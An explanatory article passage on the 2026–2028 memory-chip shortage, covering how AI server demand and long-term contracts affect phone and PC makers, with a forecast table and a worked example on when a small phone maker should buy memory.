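High prices also reduce demand. A customer in Hong Kong told AFP that he had added memory to his old laptop and no longer wanted a new one, and the manager of a custom PC shop there had lost half his business. IDC's forecast implies that makers will ship about 137 million fewer phones in 2027 than in 2026. Assuming 4 gigabytes of RAM per phone, that would free about 550 million gigabytes. About 32,000 of Nvidia's GB300 server racks contain that much LPDDR, so AI companies could absorb all of it. The chips differ, but memory makers can shift production between them over time.

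A fall in AI spending would therefore matter more than weak phone sales. *Think PC prices are bad now?* (Hunt, 2026) reports that IDC doubted even such a fall would revive the PC market. One reason may be that multi-year agreements and fixed AI orders already cover about half of the available DRAM and NAND capacity.

Those agreements could also make prices fall faster for everyone else. Suppose the industry makes 100 units of memory and has promised 50 to customers with long contracts. The other buyers want 60 units and compete for the remaining 50. If they then need only 45, the shortage becomes a surplus, although total demand has fallen by just 14%. Small device makers buy from the half not promised under long contracts, where prices rise and fall first.

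### Ordering now for 2027 or 2028

A phone maker usually has to choose its memory months before a product goes on sale. In December 2026, forecasts were consistent for 2027 but differed for late 2028.

| Forecast | Phone sold in late 2027 | Phone sold in late 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung: worse in 2027, tight through 2028 | Secure the quantity early, before rivals do | Expect to need an early order again |
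| IDC: relief in the second half of 2028 | Plan for higher prices | Reserve chips, but avoid fixing today's price |
| Unnamed sources: shortage until 2029 or 2030 | As for Samsung | Design the phone to work well with less memory |
| Earlier relief | Memory bought in 2026 may cost more than rivals pay | Waiting is cheaper |

Counterpoint's milder forecast is only partly good news for a small firm, because if large brands ship more phones than IDC expects, they will also compete for more memory.

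An invented example compares buying memory now with waiting nine months. A phone earns €180 before the cost of its memory, which is €100 today and will be either €130 or €70 in nine months. Buying now means borrowing the €100 at 8% a year, which adds €6 in interest. If the firm can always get chips later, buying now is more profitable on average only when the chance of the higher price is above 60%. If there is also a 10% chance that the firm finds no chips and can't build the phone, that threshold falls to 46%.

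For a phone due in 21 months, the interest rises to €14 and the threshold to 61%, even with the same 10% risk of finding no chips. The firm may also not have chosen a processor, and could end up with memory that doesn't work with the one it picks. Buying chips in December 2026 was therefore much easier to justify for a 2027 phone than for one planned for late 2028. For the later phone, a small maker would do better to reserve a quantity at a price set near delivery, if a supplier would agree, and to pick a processor that accepts more than one type of memory.
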